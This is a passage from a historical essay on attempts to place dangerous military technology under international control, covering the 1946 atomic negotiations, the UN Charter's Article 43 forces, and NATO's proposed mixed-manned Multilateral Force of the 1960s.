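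Most military technology also has civilian uses, and *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) distinguishes two ways in which these uses can get in the way of an agreement. Inspectors must look more closely when military work is hard to tell from civilian work, and they will see more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used in the armed forces and the economy.

| | Few uses | Uses throughout the armed forces and economy |
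|---|---|---|
| **Military work easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: inspection is risky, but states can often verify from a distance |
| **Military work hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: close inspection is necessary but often tolerable | Cyber weapons and drones: close inspection is necessary and exposes too much |

Nuclear technology is one of the more hopeful cases in Vaynman and Volpe's scheme. A reactor can serve civilian or military purposes, but an inspector inside one learns little about a country's tanks or shipyards. The technology had even fewer uses in 1946, when no country had an atomic power station. Vaynman and Volpe therefore give a reason to doubt that technology alone made agreement impossible. But they consider the effect of technology with political conditions held equal, and in 1946 those conditions were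 unusually bad. Stalin's government treated much ordinary information as secret, and the search for uranium would have taken foreigners across open country as well as into a few specialised plants. Washington also could not check from outside the Soviet Union. Coe and Vaynman argue that satellites later allowed the superpowers to limit some missiles without inspectors, but in 1946 satellites were many years away.

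### Congress and secrecy

Truman had chosen Baruch largely to reassure Congress. The talks also coincided with a fight over who should run atomic energy at home, which ended with the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that this timing did harm. Conservatives who supported military control at home joined the armed forces in opposing international control. Scientists, the most effective lobby for international control, spent much of their energy on the domestic bill. Bernstein found that in 1946 they gave far more thought to securing civilian control than to analysing the American plans for an international system.

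Many Americans also believed that there was a single "atomic secret" without which the Soviet Union could not build a bomb. Clinton Anderson, the secretary of agriculture, wrote to Truman that the country had no obligation to share such secrets even with its allies (*Pages 10-14 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files*, Anderson, 2023). He doubted that Russia could build a bomb, and he stressed the importance of public opinion. Scientists argued that the basic physics was already public and that the main difficulty was industrial and engineering work, but they persuaded few people.

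The government had itself published a good deal. The Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project, appeared on 12 August 1945, and the Soviet secret police had it translated and 30,000 copies printed. Groves, usually the strictest about secrecy, supported publication to justify the project's cost and set limits on what people could say. Lilienthal and Wallace, who usually opposed secrecy, complained that the report gave too much away, because the complaint helped their case against military control.

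Secrecy also misled policymakers, who were deciding what to ask in return for giving up the atomic monopoly without knowing how few bombs the country had. One war plan of January 1946 assumed that the air force had 196 atomic bombs, about 28 times the real number. Truman had no clear idea of the figure and was visibly shocked when Lilienthal told him in 1947 how low it was.

These pressures explain much less about the Soviet position than about the rigidity of the American one, especially on removing the veto, which Baruch had presented to the public as essential. Stalin did not have to satisfy a legislature, and Molotov sought his approval even to add one point to a list of proposals. A better-informed and more flexible American delegation would still have had to negotiate with him. Zaidi and Dafoe themselves doubt that clearer policymaking would have produced an agreement.

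### Was failure overdetermined?

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it, so improving one part of the process would have changed little. They think success would have required very different circumstances, such as a Soviet Union willing to accept junior status, rough military parity, or leaders far more worried about an arms race.

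Suppose an agreement needed a willing Stalin, a willing Washington, an acceptable sequence of stages, and inspections both sides could tolerate. If each had an even chance and none depended on the others, the chance of getting all four would be one in sixteen. A perfect sequence of stages would raise that chance only to one in eight.

The four obstacles depended heavily on one another. A more trusting Stalin would have been less afraid of inspectors and less troubled by the stages, and his behaviour might have softened opinion in Washington. Zaidi and Dafoe cite the historian Vladislav Zubok's speculation that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. His death could then have weakened several obstacles at once. No change of wording would have prevented the failure, but it may still have depended on very few people.

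Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that this is a single case, and that one large shock could have changed the result. They therefore advise readers to learn more from how people reasoned and reacted than from the outcome. The same caution applies to their verdict that the failure was "overdetermined". One failed negotiation cannot show how often similar ones would fail, so the verdict is a judgement about motives. They acknowledge that their evidence on motives is much fuller for Washington than for Moscow.

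### The original report without Baruch's changes

Summerscales wrote in January 2026 that the Soviets were "cautiously interested" in the Acheson–Lilienthal Report but rejected the Baruch Plan at once. He cites no Soviet document for their interest. Nic Lewis, a Los Alamos historian he interviewed, thinks Moscow objected to Western inspectors and to sanctions it could not veto. Of these two, only the sanctions were new in the Baruch Plan, since the Acheson–Lilienthal Report would also have brought foreign staff into the Soviet Union.

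Without Baruch's changes, there would have been no quarrel over the veto, and Gromyko could not have accused the Americans of rewriting the UN Charter. The survey would still have come near the beginning and American disarmament near the end. The original report's mining terms were harder for Moscow to accept, because the Authority would have worked every uranium deposit itself, whereas Baruch left room for national operators. The majority plan of 1947 restored firm international ownership, which Soviet delegates attacked as a violation of sovereignty. Their reaction is only a partial test of how they would have received the original report, because the majority plan also kept the ban on vetoes.

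Oppenheimer, who had written much of that report, did not blame Baruch alone. In *Foreign Affairs* in January 1948 he called Soviet non-cooperation "a most essential part of a true answer", but asked why the United States had failed in a matter so important to its own interests. He criticized Washington for relying on UN forums when it should have approached Soviet leaders directly at the highest level. Ambassador Smith did ask to see Stalin, but that was five months after Baruch's speech, when both governments had committed themselves in public. A private offer in the spring of 1946, with an early halt to bomb production, would have tested Soviet intentions better than presenting the original text in public.

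On the evidence so far, the original report would probably have failed too, perhaps after a longer and less bitter negotiation. Most of the cables that Holloway discusses date from the last three months of 1946, when Stalin was responding to Baruch, so they cannot settle the question. A Soviet assessment from the eleven weeks between the report's publication on 28 March and Baruch's speech on 14 June would be the most useful discovery, especially if it set conditions for accepting the report. An order to prepare for a pause in the Soviet bomb programme would be even stronger evidence, since a government has little reason to plan such a pause for show. The American equivalent would be a document fixing the date on which bomb production would stop if Moscow agreed, a date that Acheson's committee and Baruch both left open.

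## Armed forces for the Security Council, 1945 to 1948

While the UN Atomic Energy Commission argued over who should own uranium mines, a second UN body was trying to assemble forces that might have punished a state for seizing one. Baruch wanted such a state punished swiftly, but the Security Council had no troops. The UN Charter set out a way to provide them, a cautious version of an older proposal to give the League of Nations its own air force.

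### Bombers for the League of Nations

Between the wars, many people believed that the bomber was becoming the strongest force in world politics. *World police for world peace* (2009) describes two proposals that usually went together, international control of civil aviation and an international air force. Governments would give up command of some or all of their military aircraft to a supranational body, probably the League of Nations. Supporters often linked the plan to total disarmament and a tribunal that would settle disputes. Some people welcomed the plan and others feared it because they saw it as the beginning of a European or world state. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, notes that Waqar Zaidi's history of the period treats aviation and atomic energy together as examples of "technological internationalism".

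France presented the most detailed official version on 5 February 1932, at the disarmament conference in Geneva. The French Delegation (1932) proposed sorting military aircraft by unladen weight, with experts to set the limits later.

| Aircraft | Owner | Who could order their use |
|---|---|---|
| Heaviest | The League | The League, which would choose the bases and organise the command |
| Middle-sized | States that promised to lend them to the League | The League, in common action against an aggressor; the owner, if another state bombed it illegally |
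| Lightest | States | The owner, at any time |

The League would have owned only the heaviest aircraft and would have controlled their release. Because it had no territory, its bombers would have been kept on members' airfields. The French text did not specify who would fly or guard them.

The plan for civil aviation came closer to addressing the danger of seizure. Only an international service under the League could build and fly airliners above a certain size, and the League could requisition them at any time. Governments would promise not to impound them, but a host preparing for war would have had a strong reason to break that promise.

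The French included an automatic exception for middle-sized aircraft. A state that suffered an illegal air raid could immediately use all its aircraft, including those earmarked for the League, if it notified the League. It did not need to wait for a vote. The rule would have reassured a country under attack, but it relied on the government that wanted its bombers back to report the raid. That government could have invented an attack and sent up its aircraft before anyone investigated.

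The same lending rule would have applied to heavy long-range artillery, large warships and large submarines. France also proposed a standing police force of national contingents, and offered a brigade, a light naval division and a group of aircraft. None of these commitments would have taken effect until every party had ratified the final treaty.

Other delegations were unimpressed. According to Time's *Arms for Disarmament*, the Germans called the plan "a beautiful fable lacking a moral", and the Italians joked that André Tardieu, the French war minister, had faced 57 armed states and proposed to create a 58th. Viscount Cecil, a British supporter of the League, thought the French should first say what arms they would give up. *France and the World Disarmament Conference* finds support in the French archives for the claim that its drafters did not mean to disarm at all. The plan also had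 a practical weakness, because the United States was outside the League and had no intention of placing forces at the League's disposal. The conference did not adopt the plan.

### Articles 43 to 47 of the Charter

The idea of an international air force returned during the Second World War. The Soviet Union proposed one in 1944 at Dumbarton Oaks, the conference in Washington where the great powers drafted the outline of the United Nations. American military planners thought a multinational force impractical, and Secretary of State Cordell Hull had to reassure senators who feared for American autonomy. The Charter of 1945 kept the emphasis on aircraft but left them in national hands:

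- **Article 43** committed all members to make armed forces, assistance and facilities available to the Security Council "on its call". Special agreements would fix the numbers, types, readiness and general location of the forces, and each state would have to ratify its own agreement.
- **Article 44** gave a state outside the Council the right to take part in decisions about using its contingent.
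- **Article 45**, in the text published by the United Nations, required members to hold "immediately available national air-force contingents" for urgent joint action.
- **Article 46** gave the Council the job of planning the use of force, with the help of a Military Staff Committee.
- **Article 47** made up that committee from the chiefs of staff of the five permanent members, or their representatives. It would advise the Council and direct the strategy of any forces placed at the Council's disposal. The Charter left questions of command for later.

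Article 43 did not commit any state to provide a particular number of soldiers. The Council could not call on a state's forces until that state's government had signed and ratified an agreement to supply them.

### National forces on call

In February 1946 the Council told the Military Staff Committee to study Article 43 from a military point of view. A year later it asked the Committee for basic principles by 30 April 1947, and the Committee delivered a report of 41 articles that day. The annotated text in the United Nations' *Article 43* shows that all five delegations fully agreed on 25 of them, which the Council provisionally adopted in June.

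Under the agreed articles, the forces would remain national in almost every respect. The contingents would be ordinary units of national armies, navies and air forces, and their own governments would supply them and keep exclusive command of them until the Council called them out. During an operation the Military Staff Committee would direct overall strategy, but each contingent would have a commander chosen by its own government and would remain under its own country's military discipline. The commander could communicate directly with the authorities at home "on all matters".

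If the Council sent a Brazilian battalion to occupy a port, and the government in Rio de Janeiro then changed its mind and told the commander to stay where he was, the treaty would say that he should obey the Council. But he would probably obey Brazil, which appointed him, pays him and can court-martial him. On paper the Council controlled release, since only its decision could put these forces to work under the Charter, but each government kept title and custody. The arrangement resembled the middle row of the French table, with nothing in the top row.

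France and China wanted to go further and let a government use its contingent for self-defence or in a national emergency, provided it resumed its obligations as soon as possible. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union refused. Hill writes in *The Military Staff Committee* that the proposal seemed to let governments go back on their promises. The three powers' objection was reasonable, but refusing the exception would not have changed much, because a government that thought itself in danger would have used its own troops anyway.

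### Equal or comparable contributions

The five powers agreed to provide most of the force at first, which British planners took to mean two-thirds. The powers' dispute over how to divide this burden among themselves stopped the Council's work.

The United States, Britain, France and China wanted "comparable" contributions. Each power would make a similar effort overall, but one might send mostly ships and another mostly infantry. The Soviet Union wanted equality in both strength and composition, so that each would send the same number of divisions, bombers and ships. The Council could grant an exception if a permanent member asked for one.

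Under strict equality, the weakest permanent member in each category would have set the limit for all five. If one had no aircraft carriers, the others could not have contributed any. Hill suggests that the Soviet Union favored strict equality mainly because it lacked certain equipment. The exceptions would have softened the rule, but presumably any permanent member could have vetoed one.

The majority's rule had a different fault, because nobody had defined "comparable". If the United States sent three carriers and the Soviet Union sent ten divisions, the two governments could have argued indefinitely about whether the contributions matched. The rule would probably have given the Americans most of the force's long-range air and sea power, and therefore the main role in any distant operation. The Soviet Union could have accepted that only if it trusted how the Americans would use that power.

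### Bases and withdrawal

The Soviet Union wanted each contingent to stay inside its own country when the Council was not using it, except for troops occupying former enemy states. The United States, Britain and China wanted governments to be free to station contingents anywhere they had a legal right to be. France listed the permitted kinds of territory but also allowed bases abroad.

Geography explains much of this. Soviet divisions could reach much of Europe and Asia from home, whereas American divisions would have had to cross an ocean. The majority could fairly argue that a force meant to act promptly anywhere in the world could not keep all its troops at home. But each contingent would have remained under its own country's exclusive command until the Council called on it. American bombers at a foreign airfield would therefore normally have been under American orders, and Washington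 could have justified their presence as a duty to the United Nations.

The majority text called for forces to withdraw as soon as possible after finishing their task, at times fixed by the Council. The Soviet text gave them 30 to 90 days unless the Council decided otherwise.

The veto magnified this difference, and each side preferred the rule that made its own veto more useful. Suppose American troops have restored order in a country near the Soviet border and Moscow wants them out. Under the majority text, the United States could veto every proposed withdrawal date and claim that withdrawal was not yet possible. Under the Soviet text, the troops would have to leave on schedule unless the Council voted to extend their stay, and the Soviet Union could veto the extension.

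Geib sees national sovereignty as central to both the American and the Soviet attitudes to an international force. This explains what the two powers agreed on, since both kept command of their own units. It explains less about their disagreement over bases and withdrawal, where the Soviet Union was trying to limit American reach and the United States was trying to preserve it.

### The size of the force

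In late June 1947 the Council asked the Committee for provisional figures, hoping they would help settle the argument over contributions. The estimates below did not commit any government. They come from The Harvard Crimson's *House Passes Legislation Enabling Hawaii To Form Constitution, Become the 49th State*, a column of short news reports dated 30 June.

| | United States | Britain, with China agreeing | France |
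|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers | 1,250 | 600 | 775 |
| Fighters | 2,250 | 400 | 300 |
| Other aircraft | 300 | 200 | 200 |
| **All aircraft** | **3,800** | **1,200** | **1,275** |
| Army divisions | 20 | 8 to 12 | 16 |
| Battleships | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Aircraft carriers | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Cruisers | 15 | 6 | 9 |
| Destroyers | 84 | 24 | 18 to 24 |
| Submarines | 90 | 12 | 12 |

The Soviet officers gave no figures that day, arguing that the Council had to agree on principles first. Among the other delegations, the Americans wanted about three times as many planes as anyone else and more than seven times as many submarines. No delegation had been willing to name the enemy the force might have to fight, so there was no good way to judge whether it needed 400 fighters or 2,250.

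The powers also disagreed about how to set the air contingents' strength and readiness. The majority wanted the contingents ready enough for the urgent action that Article 45 envisaged. The Soviet Union wanted the Council to decide both within the limits of each special agreement, which was much closer to the Charter's wording.

The Council failed to agree on contributions. It adjourned the discussion on 15 July 1947 without reaching the disputed articles on bases or withdrawal, and never resumed it. The Military Staff Committee continued for another year. By the end of July 1947 all five delegations had submitted estimates, which a sub-committee tried to reconcile. Hill reports that the 1947 proposals pointed to a force of about 1,500 aircraft and 15 divisions, somewhat above the first British figures. British officials noticed in December that the numbers were converging, but doubted that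 this meant much while the principles were unsettled. Their doubts proved justified when the Soviet chairman, Vasiliev (1948), told the Council in *Letter dated 2 July 1948* that the Committee could go no further until the Council resolved the differences in the April 1947 report.

No state has ever concluded an agreement under Article 43. The Council backed South Korea in 1950 while the Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings. Governments volunteered troops, who fought under an American commander, and the Military Staff Committee did not direct them. That November the General Assembly recommended that members keep units ready to serve the UN when the Council or the Assembly recommended it. Each government could still decide whether to send them.

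### What this meant for atomic control

Baruch's staff had seen the difficulty before his speech. *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy 1945-1947* (Schnabel, 1996) describes a conversation on 21 May 1946 between Fred Searls and the American officers assigned to the Military Staff Committee. Searls said that Baruch's group was considering a ban on using atomic bombs, enforced by atomic attack on any state that broke it. The group knew that a permanent member could veto such an attack in the Council, so it was considering a separate treaty whose members would promise to act outside the Council if necessary. It was also considering storing atomic bombs under UN control in the Azores, Cairo, Karachi, Burma and the Philippines.

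This was the closest anyone in Baruch's circle came to proposing an international atomic force. The United Nations might have controlled the storage sites, but it had no guards to defend them and no bombers to carry the weapons. Britain ruled Karachi and Burma and had troops in Egypt, the Philippines were still American, and the Azores belonged to Portugal, which had lent bases there to Britain and the United States during the war. The bombs would have been nominally international, but kept in places that American or British forces could reach first. The officers told Searls they could offer no guidance until the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, had defined their own position.

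Baruch then asked the chiefs individually how to make punishment automatic. Admiral William Leahy suggested letting the Security Council authorize atomic retaliation by majority vote. The chiefs' letters reached Baruch on 18 June, four days after he announced the policy.

American officers also saw uses for the veto. In a discussion with Hancock recorded by the State Department, General George Kenney, the air force's representative on the Military Staff Committee, suggested that the Committee should check whether the conditions for giving up American bombs had been met. One merit of the idea was that it would keep the veto. The United States could then have blocked its own disarmament, even though the Baruch Plan would have stopped the Soviet Union from vetoing punishment.

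Even if the veto over punishment had been removed, the Council would still have needed agreements under Article 43 to obtain armed forces, and the Charter gave strategic direction of those forces to the Military Staff Committee. If the Soviet Union had seized an atomic plant, the committee planning the military response would have included a Soviet general. The other powers could have excluded him only by changing the Charter or acting outside it, as Searls had suggested.

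The proposed forces were also far too small for such a war. At full strength, 20 American divisions would have contained about 280,000 men. In January 1945 American intelligence officers expected the Soviet Union to keep about 3 million under arms after the war. The Joint Chiefs concluded in August 1944 that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could defeat the other, even with British help. The atomic bomb changed that calculation, but the 1947 estimates included no atomic bombs. Hill explains that the planners did not expect the Council's forces to fight a major war between great powers, because the veto would prevent it.

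Such a force might have recaptured a plant from a small state, if the permanent members had agreed to send it. To punish the Soviet Union, the United States and its allies would have had to go to war using their own forces, including atomic bombs for as long as the United States kept them.

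## The Multilateral Force: a jointly owned NATO missile fleet, 1960 to 1966

In the early 1960s American officials proposed the Multilateral Force, which no government could have withdrawn from, unlike the national contingents planned for the Security Council. NATO members would jointly own a fleet of ships carrying nuclear missiles, and sailors from several countries would crew each ship. The fleet was never built, but the records of the proposal show in unusual detail what American officials were willing to share.

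### Europe's dependence on an American decision

NATO's European members relied on American nuclear weapons to deter a Soviet attack, and only the American president could order their use. The threat to use them was credible while the Soviet Union had little ability to strike back at North America. Once the Soviets had long-range missiles, a president who used nuclear weapons to save Hamburg might lose New York, and Europeans began to ask whether he would take that risk.

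A government that doubted the American president could build its own nuclear weapons. Britain had tested a bomb in 1952 and France in 1960. American officials feared that West Germany would be next, alone or with French help, although West Germany had promised in 1954 not to produce nuclear weapons. A German bomb would have alarmed the Soviet Union and the allies that Germany had occupied twenty years earlier. American officials hoped that a share in a joint force would satisfy the Germans, and that Britain and France might eventually give up their separate arsenals.

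Few Germans seem to have wanted a bomb. *Security Cooperation as a Way to Stop the Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* (Lahti 2009) reports a survey of the West German elite from the summer of 1964. Of those who answered, 95 per cent thought a national nuclear force was not worth its cost, and 90 per cent thought the country's security depended fully or largely on the American deterrent. On the joint fleet, 34 per cent were clearly in favour and 34 per cent definitely against.

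### From five submarines to 25 surface ships

Secretary of State Christian Herter made the first offer in December 1960. He suggested that the United States commit five submarines with 80 Polaris missiles to NATO, provided the Europeans came up with a system for managing them (Kustnetsov, 2004, *The Multilateral Force debates*). President John Kennedy took up the idea in May 1961 but stressed that Europe needed conventional forces more.

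His officials were candid about the fleet's limited military value. The State Department's *Instructions for the Permanent Representative to the North Atlantic Council (Finletter)*, from June 1962, told the American ambassador to explain that existing and planned forces could already deal with the Soviet targets. If the allies still wanted a new force, the United States would join one with up to about 200 missiles, as long as it was at sea and the members jointly owned, financed, controlled and manned it. Each ship would need a crew of at least three nationalities, so that none predominated.

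These conditions addressed the danger of seizure. Unlike the plants proposed in 1946, a ship on the high seas has no host country, and because the crews would have been mixed, a government could have ordered only some of a ship's sailors to bring it home. A host country might still have seized ships in its harbours, but only the few that were in port at the time.

In December 1962 Kennedy met the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, at Nassau in the Bahamas. The United States had just cancelled Skybolt, a missile that Britain needed to keep its bombers useful. Kennedy agreed to supply Polaris instead, and the two men endorsed two kinds of NATO force. The Press' *Details Of Nuclear Force Proposals* (1963), a New Zealand newspaper report, explains the difference:

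- **National units assigned to NATO**, under paragraph 6 of the agreement. Britain would contribute its bombers and the United States three Polaris submarines. They would keep their national crews, and either government could withdraw them if it believed that its supreme national interests required this.
- **A multilateral force**, under paragraph 8. NATO, or a group of its members, would own the ships and missiles. The crews would wear a common uniform and sail under a common flag.

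The leaders did not make clear which of these they had promised. Two years later Denis Healey, the British defence secretary, read the Nassau text as calling for equal contributions from the two countries, with no mention of mixed crews. Robert McNamara, his American counterpart, said everyone had assumed the force at sea would have mixed crews.

French policy then made the plan more urgent. On 14 January 1963 President Charles de Gaulle rejected the plan and refused to let Britain into the Common Market, the forerunner of the European Union. Later that month he signed a treaty of cooperation with West Germany, which officials in Washington suspected might lead to nuclear cooperation. On 24 January Kennedy (1963) announced in *Statement by the President on the Proposed Multilateral NATO Nuclear Force* that the diplomat Livingston Merchant would lead the American negotiations.

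Merchant's team offered surface ships instead of submarines. They argued that the ships would cost less and be ready sooner, that crews would be easier to train, and that European yards could build them. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the navy's nuclear propulsion programme, had also argued against letting foreign crews aboard nuclear submarines, according to a New York Times article of December 1965 reprinted in NATO's *Negotiations of Articles I and II the NPT* (2018). The eventual design called for 25 vessels resembling merchant ships, each carrying eight Polaris missiles. Franz Josef Strauss, a former West German defence minister, called such a fleet ridiculous because the ships would be too easy to sink. Kennedy was less sure, and pointed to the search for the *Anzoátegui*, a Venezuelan freighter that rebels had just hijacked, as a sign that missile ships would be hard to track.

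The United States and West Germany would each pay about 40 per cent of the cost, and the other members would share the remaining 20 per cent. Merchant's working estimate for the surface fleet was a little over $1.8 billion, but by 1965 the press was quoting $5 billion. At that price, West Germany's share would have been about $2 billion.

### The trial aboard USS Claude V. Ricketts

Many naval officers doubted that a mixed crew could run a modern warship, so the Americans arranged a trial. *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rusk to President Johnson* asked for approval in January 1964. West Germany, Greece, Turkey, Italy and Britain had agreed to take part, and the Netherlands soon joined them, but Belgium declined. The US Navy provided a guided-missile destroyer, USS *Biddle*, which it renamed *Claude V. Ricketts* that July after an admiral who had promoted the project.

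The first foreign sailors arrived in June 1964. *Destroyer with a Mixed Crew* (1964), from the American forces' newspaper Stars and Stripes, lists planned foreign contingents totaling 10 officers and 152 men, alongside 10 officers and 164 men from the United States. The largest foreign contingent was to have 49 members and the smallest 11. Everyone had to speak English before joining. The newcomers trained for several weeks beside the Americans they were replacing. They then slept in quarters assigned by job, so men of seven nations sometimes shared one compartment.

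The Big Nickel's *Mixed Manning Demonstration Was a Success*, from a site about the ship, describes a typical watch on the bridge. An Italian officer was in charge with a Dutch deputy, a German steered, and a Briton served as boatswain's mate. When a sailor broke the rules, the American captain and the senior officer from the sailor's country dealt with him together. Each navy set its own pay rates, and men from navies that issued alcohol received a few cents a day in compensation because alcohol was banned on American ships.

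Official policy limited each nation to 40 per cent of any department. The Americans made up 52 per cent of the planned crew, so they must have exceeded the limit in at least one department.

The destroyer spent five months in the Mediterranean in 1965. Its captain, Commander Thomas Fortson, told reporters that he had returned more convinced than before that mixed manning was militarily feasible (The Press, *Mixed-Manning “Feasible*, 1965). Paul Nitze, the secretary of the navy, declared the trial a success when it ended that December. Priest (2005), in *'In Common Cause'*, agrees that the trial went well but also finds inherent long-term disadvantages in mixed manning.

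The trial answered the doubts about seamanship but barely tested the harder problem of divided loyalty, because *Ricketts* remained an American warship with an American captain and second-in-command. It carried anti-aircraft and anti-submarine weapons but no Polaris missiles. If Greece and the United States had disagreed in a crisis, the Greek sailors would have been guests on an American ship. On a jointly owned ship with a captain from a third country, nobody could be sure whose orders the crew would follow.

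### Title, custody and release aboard the fleet

Under the American plan, the force itself would have owned the missiles and warheads, so that no member could claim them as its own. Crews of mixed nationality would have had custody of them, which conflicted with American law requiring American custody of nuclear warheads. Other NATO members already had missiles and aircraft that could deliver American warheads, but American soldiers guarded the warheads.

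Kennedy learned of the conflict only on the eve of Merchant's departure. The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*, by the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy, describes a discussion in February 1963 at which Kennedy at first preferred to leave the law alone. His officials wanted "symmetry of responsibility", in which the United States would exercise control at the top, by giving or withholding consent like every other member. If American guards also held the warheads on every ship, the allies would be paying for ships on which Americans still had what Bundy called a "special monopolist's relation to the warheads". Kennedy seemed to accept this, but only if members had to agree unanimously before firing.

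Merchant had defended unanimity a few days earlier at a White House meeting, describing it, according to the record, as "the reciprocal relinquishment of the veto by all". The wording is odd, because unanimity gives every member a veto over firing. Each member would have given up the power to fire the missiles alone. The United States would have accepted the same restriction as Italy or West Germany, which made the rule easier to present to allies as equal treatment. But the restriction covered only the fleet, and the United States would have kept thousands of other weapons that it could fire without anyone else's consent.

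Kennedy approved instructions that defended unanimity without apology. He also had the text revised to avoid implying that the United States would be more flexible later.

The voting rule changed during the talks. By 1964 the planners had in mind a majority of 67 per cent, which Lahti writes would have left the United States with a veto. If votes followed the cost shares, West Germany would have had one too, since without either country the other members would have had only 60 per cent of the votes. The New York Times described a third arrangement, in which the president and at least two other leaders would have to agree. The table shows how each rule would have worked.

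| Who wants to fire | Unanimity | 67 per cent, weighted by cost | The president and two others |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States and West Germany; the rest refuse | No | Yes (80 per cent) | No |
| The United States and the smaller members; West Germany refuses | No | No (60 per cent) | Yes |
| All the Europeans; the United States refuses | No | No (60 per cent) | No |

The United States would have kept its veto under all three rules, but the European members' power would have varied a great deal. The West German government disliked unanimity mainly because it would have given the other Europeans vetoes. West Germany would have done best under the weighted vote, and the smaller members worst, since they could have paid a fifth of the cost without being able to block anything.

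### German hopes and the American veto

Kennedy doubted that anyone would buy a share on these terms. He told the February meeting that the force might have no real attraction unless the United States gave up its veto, and he saw no justification for doing so, because it would amount to admitting that European interests differed from American ones. Walt Rostow, a State Department planner, thought Kennedy was misreading the Germans. He believed they distrusted the British, French and Italians, wanted to keep the United States tied to Germany, and saw a place in a nuclear force as a mark of "first-class citizenship".

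Historians still disagree about whether some leaders in Bonn saw the fleet as a first step towards a national force, and the evidence on German intentions is mixed. The Harvard Crimson's *Germany and MLF* reported that the defence minister, Kai-Uwe von Hassel, had spoken openly of persuading Washington to drop its special veto once the fleet existed. McNamara, however, said he had told von Hassel categorically that the United States would keep the veto, and believed that von Hassel accepted this. Lahti finds that internal German documents support McNamara's account.

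American officials had a strong reason to insist on the veto, since without it the other members of the joint force could have started an American nuclear war. If the Europeans had fired 200 missiles at the Soviet Union, Soviet commanders would probably have struck the United States as well, without waiting to find out whether Washington had agreed. The president would then have had to decide whether to use the rest of the American arsenal before he lost it. McNamara told the British that other countries could not be allowed to trigger the American bomber and missile forces.

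Yet the Americans would not promise to keep the veto permanently. George Ball, the under secretary of state, feared that such a promise would help de Gaulle, who argued that Washington meant to keep Europe dependent. The White House's *Guidelines for Discussions on the Nuclear Defense of the Atlantic Alliance* (1964) set out the compromise. The charter would require American consent to any firing, but the members could reconsider it if the major nations of Europe achieved full political unity, with a central authority able to decide on nuclear use. Any revision would need unanimous approval, so the United States could still block the removal of its veto.

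This clause caused one of the sharpest arguments of the talks with the new British government on 7 December 1964. Healey said it could mean the end of non-proliferation, because nuclear weapons would pass to European countries that had none. Secretary of State Dean Rusk replied that he could not imagine a united Europe that did not include France, Britain or both. In his view, the new state would inherit an existing nuclear arsenal, so the number of nuclear powers would not rise. Patrick Gordon Walker, the British foreign secretary, was more worried about raising German hopes that Washington had no intention of meeting. Ball pointed out that Britain would have its own veto. Gordon Walker answered that one country could hold out against all the others only up to a point.

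### The dilemma of the joint fleet

Suppose Soviet troops invade West Germany and the European members want to fire the fleet's missiles. If the president agrees, he can already order American weapons to attack the same targets, so the fleet adds little. If he refuses, his veto prevents the fleet from firing. If he agrees but Italy refuses, a unanimity rule prevents the fleet from firing even as American submarines do. Joint ownership does not, in any of these cases, allow Europe to retaliate when it otherwise could not.

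Without the American veto, the Europeans could have fired even if the president refused. That would have answered their original doubt about American protection. But it would also have given West Germany, Italy and other countries without nuclear weapons a share in the power to start a nuclear war, and the fleet was supposed to prevent nuclear weapons from spreading in this way.

The plan's supporters could fairly reply that independence was not its only benefit. Members would also have learned how nuclear strategy worked, helped to choose targets and gained a physical tie to the United States. Healey himself thought educational value was the most important feature of any joint force. But governments could get most of this from a committee with access to American plans, for far less than $5 billion. Healey and Gordon Walker also argued that equality depended on control and had little to do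 with who manned the ships.

Lahti concludes that Kennedy and several of his senior advisers never fully meant the offer. They hoped to keep West Germany away from France, and would have been content for the allies to reject the fleet after a fair hearing. Rostow advised that if the plan failed, it should be because the Europeans chose against it. Other officials believed in the fleet and pushed hard for it, so allied governments had trouble telling how serious Washington was.

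### Why the plan collapsed

Lyndon Johnson knew very little about the project when he became president in November 1963. In April 1964 he approved seeking an agreement by the end of the year. He later said he had thought both Kennedy and Congress were in favour, but he could not safely assume either. Congress would have had to change the law on custody, and its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which guarded nuclear secrets, was unenthusiastic.

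Only West Germany committed itself officially. In the autumn of 1964 Chancellor Ludwig Erhard suggested that West Germany and the United States sign a treaty first and let others join later. This would have created a missile fleet owned by Americans and Germans, the arrangement that most alarmed everyone else. The Dutch cabinet papers in the Wilson Center's *Present at the Undoing* show how unsure the smaller allies were. The Dutch defence minister called the force "inefficient, superfluous, and therefore undesirable", while the foreign ministry saw political advantages in it. The government joined the talks and sent sailors to *Ricketts* without ever deciding whether to join the fleet.

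France had refused to take part but had told the Germans in 1963 that it would understand if they did. In late October 1964, when an agreement looked close, France changed its position. According to Kustnetsov, French leaders now called German participation unfriendly and threatened to leave NATO and disrupt the Common Market. Erhard also faced an election soon, and France was pressing him to accept lower grain prices by 15 December, at a cost to German farmers.

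The Labour government that took office in Britain that October offered an Atlantic Nuclear Force instead. It would have combined several kinds of weapon under one command:

- four British Polaris submarines and five or six squadrons of bombers;
- American Polaris submarines;
- a smaller mixed-manned element for countries without nuclear weapons;
- possibly some American land-based missiles, with mixed crews.

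Healey said Britain would provide a third of the force's power. The submarines would keep their British crews. Ball objected that if everyone except Britain served in mixed crews, the Germans would again be second-class members. McNamara ruled out mixed crews for the land-based missiles because he wanted to hide their new design from Moscow. The Wilson Center suggests that the British plan may have served only to kill the American one. If that was its purpose, it succeeded, because the allies spent more than a year discussing it.

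The Soviet government denounced the fleet as a way of giving nuclear weapons to West Germany and called it an obstacle to a non-proliferation treaty. In private, Nikita Khrushchev had been less hostile. In a November 1964 speech that NATO reprints, the Polish leader Władysław Gomułka told his party's central committee that Khrushchev thought the fleet might tie West Germany to the United States and prevent something worse. Polish leaders strongly disagreed. Gomułka was speaking a month after Khrushchev's fall and had reason to list Khrushchev's mistakes, but the view he described is close to the American argument for the fleet.

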